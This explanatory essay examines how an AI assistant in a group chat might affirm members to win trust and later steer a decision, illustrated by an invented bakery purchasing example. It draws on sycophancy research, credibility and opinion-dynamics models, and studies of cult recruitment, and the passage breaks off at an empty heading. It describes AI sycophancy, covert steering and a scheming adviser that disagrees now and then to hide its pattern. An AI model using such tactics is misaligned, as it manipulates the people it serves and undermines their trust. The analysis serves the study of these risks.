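# Influence through agreement: how AI systems may gain trust and later sway in groups by affirming people

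## What does it mean to influence people by agreeing with them?

Influence through agreement means affirming people first and using the goodwill to steer them later. Social psychologists study the human version as ingratiation, or making oneself liked in order to get something. The AI version involves assistants and agents built on large language models. These systems often agree with their users more than the facts warrant, and some now take part in group chats.

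In an invented example, four employees of a bakery chain share a chat to choose a new packaging supplier. Priya manages the money, Daniel runs the warehouse, Ruth handles food safety and Owen chairs. For two weeks, an AI assistant in the chat agrees with or praises small things they write. When Priya writes that long payment terms matter more than fast delivery, the assistant tells her she is right. Three days later Daniel writes the opposite, and it tells him he is right too. It calls Ruth's question about ink certificates very perceptive and Owen's agenda excellent. Then it recommends a supplier called Halden, and the group will vote on Friday.

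The chat log alone does not settle whether the assistant has been softening them up.

### Three conditions

An AI system's behaviour counts as influence through agreement if three conditions hold. First, the system agrees more than the evidence warrants, or its agreement depends on who is speaking (excess). Second, an attempt to steer the same people follows (steering). Third, the system agrees because doing so helps the later attempt (purpose).

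Agreement is not excessive if the members were right. Suppose Daniel had said that the old supplier delivered late in five weeks out of twelve, and the records confirmed it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) formalise this distinction for questions with a known answer. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's reply and y* the true answer. The model agrees when y = c. Its agreement is genuine if y* = c and sycophantic if y* ≠ c. They analyse only items that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't mistake ignorance for flattery. The reply can be identical in both cases, so anyone auditing the bakery's chat also needs the delivery records.

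Many purchasing questions have no y*. Whether payment terms matter more than delivery speed depends partly on what the bakery cares about. The clause about who is speaking helps here, because Priya and Daniel took opposite sides and got the same endorsement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats favouring both sides of a moral dispute as the clearest sign of excess, since it requires inconsistent judgments. The clause also covers an assistant that endorses only true points, but could endorse Priya's and pass over Ruth's equally good ones because Priya's vote is in doubt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts a reply as sycophantic when it leaves out a relevant drawback because raising it would be uncomfortable.

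The assistant does not steer the group if it never makes a recommendation or only lists the four bids by price. It also does not steer them if they already wanted Halden.

Purpose is the hardest element to establish. Suppose the assistant gushes at everybody in every chat, even when no decision is pending, and recommends Halden because Halden made the best bid. Excess and steering are then both present but unconnected. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to describe intent without assuming that a machine has a mind. On its account, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test the paper discusses is to change what the behaviour can achieve and see whether the behaviour changes too. In the bakery, someone could tell the assistant that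 Priya alone will decide. If the compliments then shift towards Priya, they were probably meant to influence the decision. If all four members still get them, habit is the more likely explanation.

Purpose as defined here is a little wider than that notion of intent. It also covers a system that does no planning, if its training reinforced early agreement because its later recommendations were then accepted. Carroll and colleagues also discuss covertness and harm, but the definition here requires neither, so it can apply even if Halden is the best supplier on the list.

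### Sycophancy without a plan

In ordinary English, "sycophancy" implies a motive. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, collected entries from five online dictionaries, and all five mention some gain for the flatterer. AI researchers have mostly dropped that part. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and report that early writing on AI safety often treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive, while recent work treats it as a pattern in outputs, because experimenters can rarely observe intent. They also surveyed 106 experts. Some 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. For present purposes, a study that reports sycophancy is at most evidence of excessive agreement, and doesn't establish whether that agreement steered anyone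 or served a purpose.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-part rule. A reply is sycophantic if the user gave a cue, the reply moved towards that cue, and the move damaged "epistemic integrity", which means grounding in evidence, scrutiny of premises and willingness to correct. Warmth, politeness, genuine agreement and updating on new evidence do not qualify. The rule covers excessive agreement but not the influence that may follow from it. If the assistant confirms Daniel's guess about breakage rates without any figures, it is sycophantic under this rule from the first day, even if it continues for a year without ever recommending a purchase. But the rule would probably clear the assistant that endorses only Priya's sound points, because each reply is acceptable on its own.

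### Substance and manner

A person can agree with someone in substance, by adopting their position, or in manner, by acknowledging their view, stressing common ground and softening any disagreement. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. If the model says it understands why the user likes the poem and then names its flaws, it agrees only in manner. If it just says "I like the poem", it adopts the user's position without showing any warmth. Praise is different from both. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes agreement as whether a model adopts a position, and praise as how highly it rates the position, the contribution or the author. An assistant can therefore call Owen's agenda excellent without taking a position on suppliers.

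Ordinary tact is agreement in manner. The assistant could have told Daniel that his worry about late vans made sense after such a bad spring, and that the payment terms would still save more money. Common measures of sycophancy can score such replies as sycophantic even though they disagree with the person. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to sound more receptive while still telling the poster that he or she was in the wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but their scores for social sycophancy (validation, positivity, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing) rose sharply.

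They then showed 200 people original and rewritten replies side by side. Rewrites of human comments gained 1.5 points on a seven-point quality scale, while rewrites of model replies, which were presumably gentler to begin with, gained only 0.13. Participants were also more willing to take their own problems to whoever wrote the receptive version. They were judging advice to a stranger, so the result may not hold for the person being criticised. Still, it suggests that manner alone can earn some goodwill, without false endorsement. Such warmth counts as excess only if the assistant gives more of it to the member whose vote is in doubt.

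Experimenters can separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave its chatbots identical instructions on tone and varied only how they responded to users' views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared the components statistically. The share of arguments supporting the user's leaning was a better predictor than agreement of how far people's choices converged, and flattery was the weakest predictor. If that also holds in the bakery, the assistant's compliments to Owen matter less than the arguments it supplies for what Priya already thinks.

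### Honest versions of the same sequence

Some respectable work also starts with validation and moves to challenge. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), clinicians discussed how a chatbot should treat a client. One thought the client needed validation in that situation, another stressed that challenge has to come later, and several warned that agreeing by default doesn't help. A therapist who validates now so that the client can bear a challenge next month meets the definition's criteria of steering and purpose. Only the criterion of excess excludes this case, since the therapist can call a client's anger understandable without endorsing the client's account of the quarrel.

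Consensus-building works the same way. Owen might point out that all four members want fewer late deliveries, which helps any later proposal about delivery. This is honest if it is true and he would give Priya and Daniel the same summary. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is far stricter. It instructs its AI guide not to advocate for or against the policy under discussion, and not to praise, validate or criticise a participant's stance. These rules prohibit the affirmation that the strategy depends on, along with some ordinary tact.

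### Where the behaviour could come from

Suppose the bakery's assistant does meet all three conditions. Perhaps the operator, a reseller who earns commission from Halden, gave it a hidden instruction to befriend each member before mentioning Halden. Perhaps the developer trained it with a reward that rose whenever users accepted a recommendation, and conversations that opened with plenty of endorsement scored better, though nobody had asked for that. Or perhaps the model had to close the purchase by the end of the month and inferred that Daniel would be easier to persuade if it backed him first.

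Training can reinforce early praise for its effect on a later vote only if the reward covers the whole conversation. If raters score each reply on its own, agreement earns reward immediately, and the natural result is plain sycophancy. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that optimising over longer horizons gives a system more opportunities for manipulation.

The chat log could look identical in all three cases. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had a language model respond to 948 situations as a character that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters for approval, and one that agrees to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the text identified the character correctly 57.8% of the time. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onward. The probes might partly have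 been reading the instruction to play a character, though a check without such instructions still reached 96.7%. The flatterer was the easiest to recognise from its text, at 72%, and an assistant with more restraint would presumably be harder to recognise.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the origins of the strategy. In studies with 10,101 people, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. In one condition they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they let it choose its own methods but told it not to deceive. The second condition resembles a model that works out the strategy itself, except that the researchers supplied the goal.

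Where the behaviour comes from affects who is to blame and how to fix it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests that one can impute an intention to an AI system from its designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect. The reseller's hidden instruction fits easily on that list. If training produced the behaviour without anyone asking for it, foreseeable effect may be the only basis left. Deleting the hidden instruction fixes the reseller's assistant but not the other two.

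### Two links and three outcomes

The strategy has two steps, and either can fail. First, agreement leads the person to trust or like the assistant, as when Daniel thinks well of it after two weeks. Second, that trust changes the person's opinion or action, as when Daniel comes to support Halden because he thinks well of the assistant. But Daniel may enjoy the endorsements and still vote for the old supplier. He may also vote for Halden because of the price table, in which case the praise didn't influence his vote. The evidence for the first step is much stronger than for the second.

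Studies measure three outcomes along this path: trust, opinion change, and action. Trust has at least two parts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) separates beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. Two weeks of endorsement might convince Daniel that the assistant is on his side but leave him unsure whether it can read a contract. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that trust and rapport are a basis for both rational persuasion and manipulation. Opinion change is the difference between a person's stated view before and after an exchange. Action, in the bakery, means the vote or the signed order.

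Changing people's attitudes and getting them to act are less closely related than one might expect. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across 15 experimental conditions was 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could still be moderate. However, packing the conversation with facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting signatures, which is hard to explain if both outcomes reflect a single kind of influence.

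Liking a conversation is also different from being persuaded by it. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people, most of whom discussed feminism aloud with GPT-4o. Sycophancy was associated with how the conversation felt but not with opinion change. This null result is weak because nearly every conversation contained sycophancy, which left little to compare against. Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether they worked. Counting an assistant's compliments would therefore be a poor way to estimate its effect on a vote.

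### What a third person adds

Nearly everything so far could happen to Daniel alone with the assistant. A multiparty setting, a conversation with at least three participants, also has bystanders. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that human flattery often has an audience that can approve of it or mock it, whereas AI sycophancy usually happens in private. In the bakery's chat, the assistant has an audience. Ruth can see it tell Priya and Daniel opposite things, a check that no private user has. She may also conclude from all the endorsements that Daniel knows what he is doing.

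The assistant can form alliances too, particularly if it can message people privately. The board game Diplomacy, in which players bargain in private before they move, shows some of the ways it might do this. The annotation guide in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) lists compliments, reassurance, apologies and sharing personal thoughts as ways of building rapport. In one of its sample messages, a player proposes keeping something between the two of them. The assistant would be doing something similar if it privately told Priya that she is the only one who understands the budget.

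When a group of four decides by majority vote, three votes are enough, so an assistant that has won over Priya, Daniel and Owen can ignore Ruth. If two of them already favour Halden, it needs to persuade only one more. The decision could then change without any change in the group's average trust.

Group members also see one another agree. High consensus in human groups is known to strengthen the pressure to conform, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of whether panels of AI advisers have the same effect. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were more willing to adopt expressions from partners whose wording was close to their own and to the group's centre, and less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. An assistant that echoes everyone moves towards that centre, though a visible AI label makes people less willing to adopt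 its wording. Once three colleagues have said yes to Halden in front of her, Ruth is responding to them as much as to the assistant, which she may never have trusted.

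## Why might agreement earn influence in a group?

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, thought that a person first earns standing in a group by conforming and can later use it to deviate. He was trying to explain why social psychologists of his day described leaders both as upholding the group's norms and as free to change them. In his view, both descriptions could be true at different times.

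### Conform first, deviate later

Hollander used the term "idiosyncrasy credit" for the good impressions that other members of a group have of a person. The more credit a person has, the further they can depart from the group's expectations before the others impose sanctions. People gain credit by conforming and doing good work, and lose it through odd behaviour and poor work. At zero, the others stop regarding the person as a member. In Hollander's example, the consequences of growing a beard would be disastrous for some fraternity men and hardly noticeable for others.

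On this theory, the bakery's assistant builds up credit for two weeks and then spends it on Halden. But conforming, in Hollander's theory, means meeting the group's expectations, which is different from agreeing with each member. If the four expect anyone with a view on suppliers to argue for it openly, an assistant that backs Priya on Monday and Daniel on Thursday breaks that norm. Expectations also vary with the role. If the group expects an assistant to check figures, it fails at its job when it agrees too easily.

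Competence matters too. Hollander expected it to count most in groups with a task to do, and likeability to count most in mainly social groups. A purchasing committee has a task, so the assistant would probably earn more credit by getting the delivery statistics right than by praising Owen's agenda. Hollander also thought that a leader's standing depends on whether members believe the leader strongly and sincerely wants to belong. That condition is hard for an assistant to meet when its operator earns a commission.

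Most importantly, Hollander warned that plenty of credit need not lead to influence, because credit is permission to deviate from the group. The group may let the assistant recommend Halden and then ignore the recommendation. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect that early conformity earns goodwill than that the goodwill changes a vote.

The 1958 article contains no experiment, but Hollander ran one in 1960, planting a confederate in groups that worked on a shared problem. The confederate had more influence if he broke the group's procedures late than if he broke them from the start. The confederate was also unusually good at the task, so the result concerns conformity by a visibly competent person.

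### The dissenter who never gives way

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici gave almost the opposite advice. He argued that a minority gains influence by disagreeing consistently, because the conflict makes everyone else look harder at the question. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) argue that members of the majority avoid adopting the minority's answer in public because that would make them openly deviant, but that trying to see what the minority saw can change their private judgment. If that is right, a lone dissenter in the bakery would do better in a secret ballot than in a show of hands, and agreeing for two weeks first would only make the dissent look less consistent.

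Moscovici and Personnaz tested whether dissent privately changes perception itself. A confederate called blue slides green, and participants then reported the colour of the afterimage. Sorrentino, King and Leo, in *The influence of the minority on perception*, could not replicate the result with the original measuring procedure or an alternative, and their further data suggested that participants' suspicion was part of the explanation. This weakens the most dramatic evidence for Moscovici's theory, but the theory only requires dissent to change what people think, not what they see.

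There is also a reason to listen to dissenters that doesn't involve conflict. In the model of *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, people give extra weight to those who often hold unusual opinions, because such opinions are more likely to be independent. Rare views then have more influence than their share of the population would suggest. According to the paper, there is no known direct test of whether people have this preference for originality.

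Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom compared the two strategies in 1982. They found that dissent worked best when it followed initial conformity with the majority, according to *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017). This is the most direct support for the order Hollander proposed, though the dissenters were human and the theory leaves open how an AI member would fare.

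Curşeu and colleagues also studied 537 students who worked in 92 groups for a semester. Each group drew a map of the course's concepts, and the researchers scored its complexity from the number and variety of the links. Groups with more dissent drew more complex maps when members felt accepted by one another, but dissent was not significantly related to complexity when acceptance was low. This fits the idea that members need some credit before dissent is useful. But the study is correlational, and a map's complexity doesn't show whether dissenters got their way. The researchers also didn't record whether the dissenters had agreed with anyone first.

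*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) included rough versions of both strategies in an experiment with AI agents. In the study, 127 people discussed questions with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds of group chat. For some participants, all three agents disagreed throughout. For others, one agent disagreed throughout while two took the participant's side, which is close to Moscovici's dissenter. In a third condition, the two supporters changed sides, one in the third round and one in the fourth, which is closer to Hollander's strategy.

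On factual questions, people's opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed from the start, and least when only one agent dissented. The gap between disagreeing from the start and agreeing first, then switching, was medium to large. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. So agreeing first did not beat unanimous opposition, although the comparison is a bit unfair because the switching agents had fewer rounds to argue. The measure also counts movement away from the agents' position.

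The participants' comments are perhaps more useful here than the averages. Some dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and treated the dissenter as more independent. When supporters switched without explanation, some participants suspected that the change was orchestrated. Others became more confident as agreement grew. Hollander's and Moscovici's accounts each seem to fit some participants, depending on what the participant thinks the agreement means.

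### What a rational listener learns from agreement

Suppose Priya feels no warmth towards the assistant and only wants to know whether it is reliable. She holds several independent beliefs about suppliers, each with 70% confidence. She thinks the assistant is equally likely to be informed, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time.

An informed speaker agrees with her if both are right or both are wrong:

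P(agree | informed) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(agree | guessing) = 0.50

Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is informed by 0.66/0.50, or 1.32. Five agreements multiply them by about 4, which raises the probability from 50% to about 80%. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.34/0.50, or 0.68, and five of them lower the probability from 50% to about 13%. Priya has not checked any of the claims. She is judging the assistant by her own beliefs, which is reasonable if they are right more often than not.

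Now the assistant contradicts a sixth belief, that Halden is too expensive. After five agreements, Priya thinks the assistant has an 82% chance of being right about a new question (0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5). Bayes' rule gives her new confidence in her own belief:

(0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82) ≈ 0.34

If a stranger had contradicted her, her confidence would have fallen by 20 points, to 50%. If the speaker had already disagreed with her five times about other things, it would have fallen by only 4 points, to 66%. It fell by 36 points because the speaker had often agreed with her instead.

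The contradiction also reduces Priya's trust, much as in Hollander's theory. It lowers the probability that the assistant is informed from 80% to 73%, while the same remark would lower a stranger's from 50% to 40%. Hollander suggested that people of high standing lose less credit for a given deviation, and these figures fit that, at least when the comparison is with a stranger. After its five agreements, the assistant could contradict Priya three times and still be more credible than somebody she had just met.

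When someone agrees with Priya, how much she learns about whether they are well informed depends on how sure she already was. If her confidence is p, an informed speaker agrees with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5 this equals 0.5, the same as for a guesser, so she learns nothing from the agreement. At p = 0.95 it equals 0.86, and one agreement multiplies the odds that the speaker is informed by 1.72. The easiest way to look well informed is therefore to endorse what people already feel certain about. Several agreements add up only if the beliefs are independent. If all five of Priya's views follow from one worry about cash, endorsing all five is little more evidence than endorsing the worry.

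*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases a theory of news on the same inference. In the model, readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality rate it higher if its reports match what they already expected, even if they are not vain and do not enjoy flattery. Newspapers then slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to look accurate, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

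Their model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about the truth. If Priya can check each claim against the delivery records, the odds that the assistant is informed rise by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5) with each correct answer, and five correct answers bring the probability to about 95%. A wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.2, which cancels almost three correct ones. Once she has checked, it makes no difference whether the assistant agreed with her. An assistant seeking trust therefore has a reason to agree on questions nobody can check, but should be accurate with someone who has good records.

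The calculation applies only to agreement about facts. Telling Owen that his agenda is excellent gives him no such evidence, so if praise works, it must work in some other way, such as through liking, which studies of ingratiation measure.

### A listener who suspects a plan

The argument depends on an informed speaker being more likely to agree than an uninformed one. If Priya knows that the assistant always agrees, the probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1, and no number of agreements will change her estimate of whether the assistant is informed.

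Usually she would only suspect it. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that the assistant is a schemer and splits the other 95% evenly between informed and guessing. A schemer agrees about everything until the question that matters, then contradicts her whatever the truth is. An informed speaker would agree five times in a row only about one time in eight, but a schemer would do so every time. After five agreements, the probability that the assistant is a schemer rises from 5% to about 40%, while the probability that it is informed stays at about 48%.

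If the assistant now tells her that Halden is affordable after all, her belief falls from 70% to 57%. If it had said so at their first meeting, her belief would have fallen to 52%, so its five agreements have made it slightly less persuasive than a stranger. Two agreements would have made it more persuasive than a stranger, but by less than two percentage points. An assistant that schemed more cleverly would occasionally disagree about something unimportant, so that its record looked like an informed speaker's.

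Surprisingly little suspicion is enough to weaken the strategy in this result, but the result assumes that Priya does the calculation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a similar problem that includes the adviser's choices. One person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the adviser's reliability only from their actions. Advisers become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. At some point, the enemy gains more by exploiting that reputation than by keeping it.

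In laboratory games like this, most people who receive advice are not especially careful in the decisive round if the adviser has not lied so far. Real listeners may therefore be easier to exploit than the suspicious version of Priya, though some users give less weight to what a chatbot says when they recognise it as sycophantic.

In Sobel's model, a hostile adviser must first give the listener real help, because reputation comes from useful information or services. Agreement takes less effort, since the assistant can endorse Daniel's guess about breakage rates without knowing anything about breakage. But the trust lasts only until Daniel can check the guess. Sobel's reasoning also suggests that the assistant is more likely to betray that trust when the gain is large. Betraying Daniel over one order of flour would lose the assistant all its later chances, but a three-year packaging contract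 might be worth that loss. An operator who can start again with another bakery has less to lose in either case.

A schemer is easier to catch in a shared chat, because each member can see what it tells the others. An informed speaker or a guesser would have only one answer to whether payment terms matter more than fast delivery. Once Ruth sees the assistant endorse both answers with no sign that it changed its mind, she knows it is neither an informed speaker nor a guesser.

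### From one listener to several

The standard way to extend this to a group is a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, with more weight on the people they trust more. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, write it as

x(t+1) = W x(t)

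where x(t) lists the opinions in round t, and each row of W lists the weights that one person gives to everyone, including themselves. The weights in a row add up to 1, so any extra trust in the assistant comes out of somebody else's share.

Suppose the bakery's members rate their support for Halden from 0 to 100. Priya starts at 30, Daniel at 40, Ruth at 24 and Owen at 50, an average of 36. The assistant starts at 90. Each member gives it a weight of 20% and spreads the remaining 80% equally over the four humans. If the assistant also weights all five participants equally, opinions converge, and the assistant's share of the final view is

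w / (w + 0.8)

where w is the average weight that the members give it. With w at 20%, the share is 20% and the group settles at 46.8. If Priya alone raises her weight to 30%, w rises to 22.5% and the group settles at 47.9. If all four raise theirs to 30%, the assistant's share is 27% and the group settles at 50.7. The group now leans slightly towards Halden, although no single member's trust changed by much.

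An assistant promoting Halden would not average its view with anyone's. If it stays at 90 and every member gives it some weight, the whole group eventually reaches 90 in the DeGroot model, however small the weights. Trust affects only how fast this happens, which matters because the vote is on Friday. After three rounds, the group's average is 62.4 at the lower weight and 71.5 at the higher one.

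People rarely give way so completely. He and colleagues also describe the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which keeps each person partly attached to their first opinion:

x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) x(1)

Here I is the identity matrix and S holds each person's susceptibility. Susceptibility ranges from 0, for someone who never changes their view, to 1, for someone with no attachment to their starting view. In the last row of the table, each member has a susceptibility of 0.5.

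| Average support for Halden (members start at 36, assistant at 90) | All give the assistant 20% | Priya gives 30%, the rest 20% | All give 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant averages like everyone else, final view | 46.8 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Assistant never moves, after three rounds | 62.4 | 64.9 | 71.5 |
| Assistant never moves, members half attached to first views, final view | 45.0 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

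Winning a little trust from everyone moves the group several times as far as winning the same amount from one person. But the gain changes which way the group leans only if the group was already close to switching sides. In the last row, the assistant wins ten points of weight from every member, and the group still leans against Halden. The ten-point figure is invented, because the credibility calculation gives a reason why agreement could raise the weights but not by how much.

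He and colleagues fitted both models to discussions among AI agents. In each discussion, five copies of the same language model, each with a different starting attitude, spent 20 rounds discussing an invented person called Noah, and a classifier scored how positive each message was. Copies of DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost exactly, while copies of Mistral Large fitted it worst. In the Friedkin–Johnsen version, average susceptibility was above 0.8 for all five language models tested, so the agents were quite open to one another's views. These results support averaging as a description of how some AI agents combine opinions. But because the researchers estimated a single fixed W for each discussion, the results can't show whether an agent gains weight by agreeing.

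The averaging model also has members treat each colleague's opinion as that colleague's own, even when much of it came from the assistant a round earlier. This is a weakness in the model, but real people may do the same. Suppose Ruth distrusts the assistant and gives it no weight, while the other three give it 30%. The average weight is then 22.5%, the same as when only Priya was won over, and the group's average opinion is also the same in the first two rows of the table. The assistant has slightly more influence than if all four had given it 20%, and its opinion still reaches Ruth through Priya, Daniel and Owen.

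## What do studies of cult recruitment show?

The Unification Church, a religious movement founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, became notorious in the 1970s for being very affectionate towards possible recruits before telling them much about its beliefs. Sociologists spent long periods with its members, and one recorded which guests stayed. The parallel with AI assistants is loose, because recruiters relied more on praise, attention and company than on agreeing with what guests already thought. They also asked people to give up careers and homes, a far bigger request than changing a packaging supplier.

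### Friends first, doctrine later

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied the movement's first American followers, using invented names to disguise them. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates, and people who took an interest but never joined. By then the group had 21 converts, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them.

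Their model of conversion has seven conditions. Three describe the person beforehand: long-standing distress, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and an active search for a new faith. The person then meets the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a new town, forms a bond with at least one member, and has no close outside friends who hold them back. Those six conditions are enough for someone to profess the belief. To devote their life to the group, they also need daily contact with committed members.

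In Lofland and Stark's study, people grew attached to the group's members while still finding its doctrine doubtful or even outlandish. They describe the final step in conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". A graduate student they call Lester had already turned his life over to the group's missionary, "Miss Lee", when he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect. Conversions also spread along existing friendships. Miss Lee befriended a housewife. Two of the housewife's friends followed, then the husband of one of those friends, and then his workmate.

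Members did most of their recruiting at other groups' religious gatherings, where they pretended to be seekers themselves. This tactic is the closest in the study to influence through agreement, because recruiters appeared to share their listeners' outlook.

But a bond with members and belief in the doctrine were sometimes not enough to keep someone in the group. One newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to profess the doctrine, while his wife sat through the meetings nervous and embarrassed. One night he tearfully announced that he was finished with the group. He left because of his wife, even though he still thought the group's message was probably true, and he lost that belief only months later.

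Lofland later criticised his own model. He maintained that he had never meant it for wider use, according to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on him. In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977), he objected that it left out too much of what converts do for themselves, and he described how the same movement recruited a decade later. By then it recruited in five stages, which he called picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. A member would start a conversation with a stranger in a public place and invite them to dinner. Interested guests went on to a workshop, where members kept them busy, stayed close to them, made them feel loved and pressed them to commit.

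The New York Review of Books describes a recruit, Chris, who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner. He wasn't allowed to know until then that Moon was supposed to be the Messiah.

### Love bombing

Members of the American branch coined the phrase "love bombing" in the 1970s for this concentrated display of affection. The Children of God, another new religion, also used the phrase. Critics adopted it to describe a manipulative technique, and people now also apply it to the behavior of romance scammers and abusive partners.

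The sociologist Eileen Barker discussed the practice in part of a chapter of *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), her book about the British branch; "Moonie" was the popular name for a member. The Spectator's review (1984) reported that hosts never left a guest alone. In San Francisco, Barker received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Someone in Liverpool once told her that she had a beautiful nose, but she noted that this compliment was unique, which suggests that the British were more restrained.

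*Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a weekend at one of the Californian workshops, which had the fiercer reputation. Galanti, an anthropologist, attended under an assumed identity, expecting to find brainwashing. She did not find it, but was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her.

### How many guests stayed

Barker's count is the best available test of whether the method worked. The church had approached her about a study, but she obtained independent funding and insisted on a full list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that she followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

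According to the Spectator's review, 10% of guests joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter ran a similar study of 104 potential converts at about the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers.

The guests were already a select group, because they had agreed to spend days with the movement. According to a summary quoted in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 of those who ever visited a centre were still members two years later. (The same summary gives looser figures for the workshops, with under 25% joining for more than a week and 5% remaining after a year.)

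By Barker's numbers, such methods were far from irresistible. Even if the workshop alone caused every conversion, it worked on about one guest in ten, and its effect lasted two years in about one in 25. Many people believed the methods were much more powerful than that. Richardson's *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements* cites a survey of 1,000 New Yorkers in which 43% agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organised religion to a cult.

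Critics of the movement thought the same numbers showed a high success rate. They pointed out that only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered his call to come forward, and that those people then went back to their jobs and families, whereas a short workshop turned 4% of its guests into full-time missionaries. The comparison is rough because workshop guests are a more select group than a stadium crowd, but the critics are right that 4% is high for such a demanding request. Even a low success rate can matter if the recruiter can try often.

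But it did not build a mass movement. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that the church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150, many indignant listeners contacted the station.

### Did affection make people join?

Guests at the London workshops had broadly the same experience, but only one in ten joined, so differences among the guests must explain much of who joined. Barker found that members tended to have certain traits beforehand, such as youthful idealism, and Lofland and Stark's converts had been drifting between churches and occult groups before they met Miss Lee. People like that might have joined a less warm group too, or the warmth might have been necessary for them but had no effect on everyone else. Retention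 figures can't show which is true.

Lofland and Stark's case histories give some reason to think that ties mattered in their own right. Five early converts professed the belief for many months without giving up much for it. They became fully committed only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them, which put her within a few dozen yards of the other three. A German immigrant's sister held out for 11 months before moving into the communal house, and within two months she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication. But people who agree to move in, or to take in a missionary, may already be on their way to commitment. Lofland and Stark also built their model from these converts, so its good fit to them is not an independent test.

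In 1980, Stark and the sociologist William Bainbridge argued that personal ties are the main path into religious groups in general, including conventional ones. Their evidence included figures from Mormon missionaries, who gained about one convert per thousand calls on strangers, but succeeded about half the time when the first meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. That gap surely overstates the effect of friendship, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already. The friends had also known each other before any missionary came, whereas a workshop host had only a weekend to get to know a guest.

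None of these studies randomly assigned guests to a warm workshop or a merely polite one, so we can conclude only that ties to members usually came before conversion and probably contributed to it, and that most people who received the affection left without joining.

### The dispute over brainwashing

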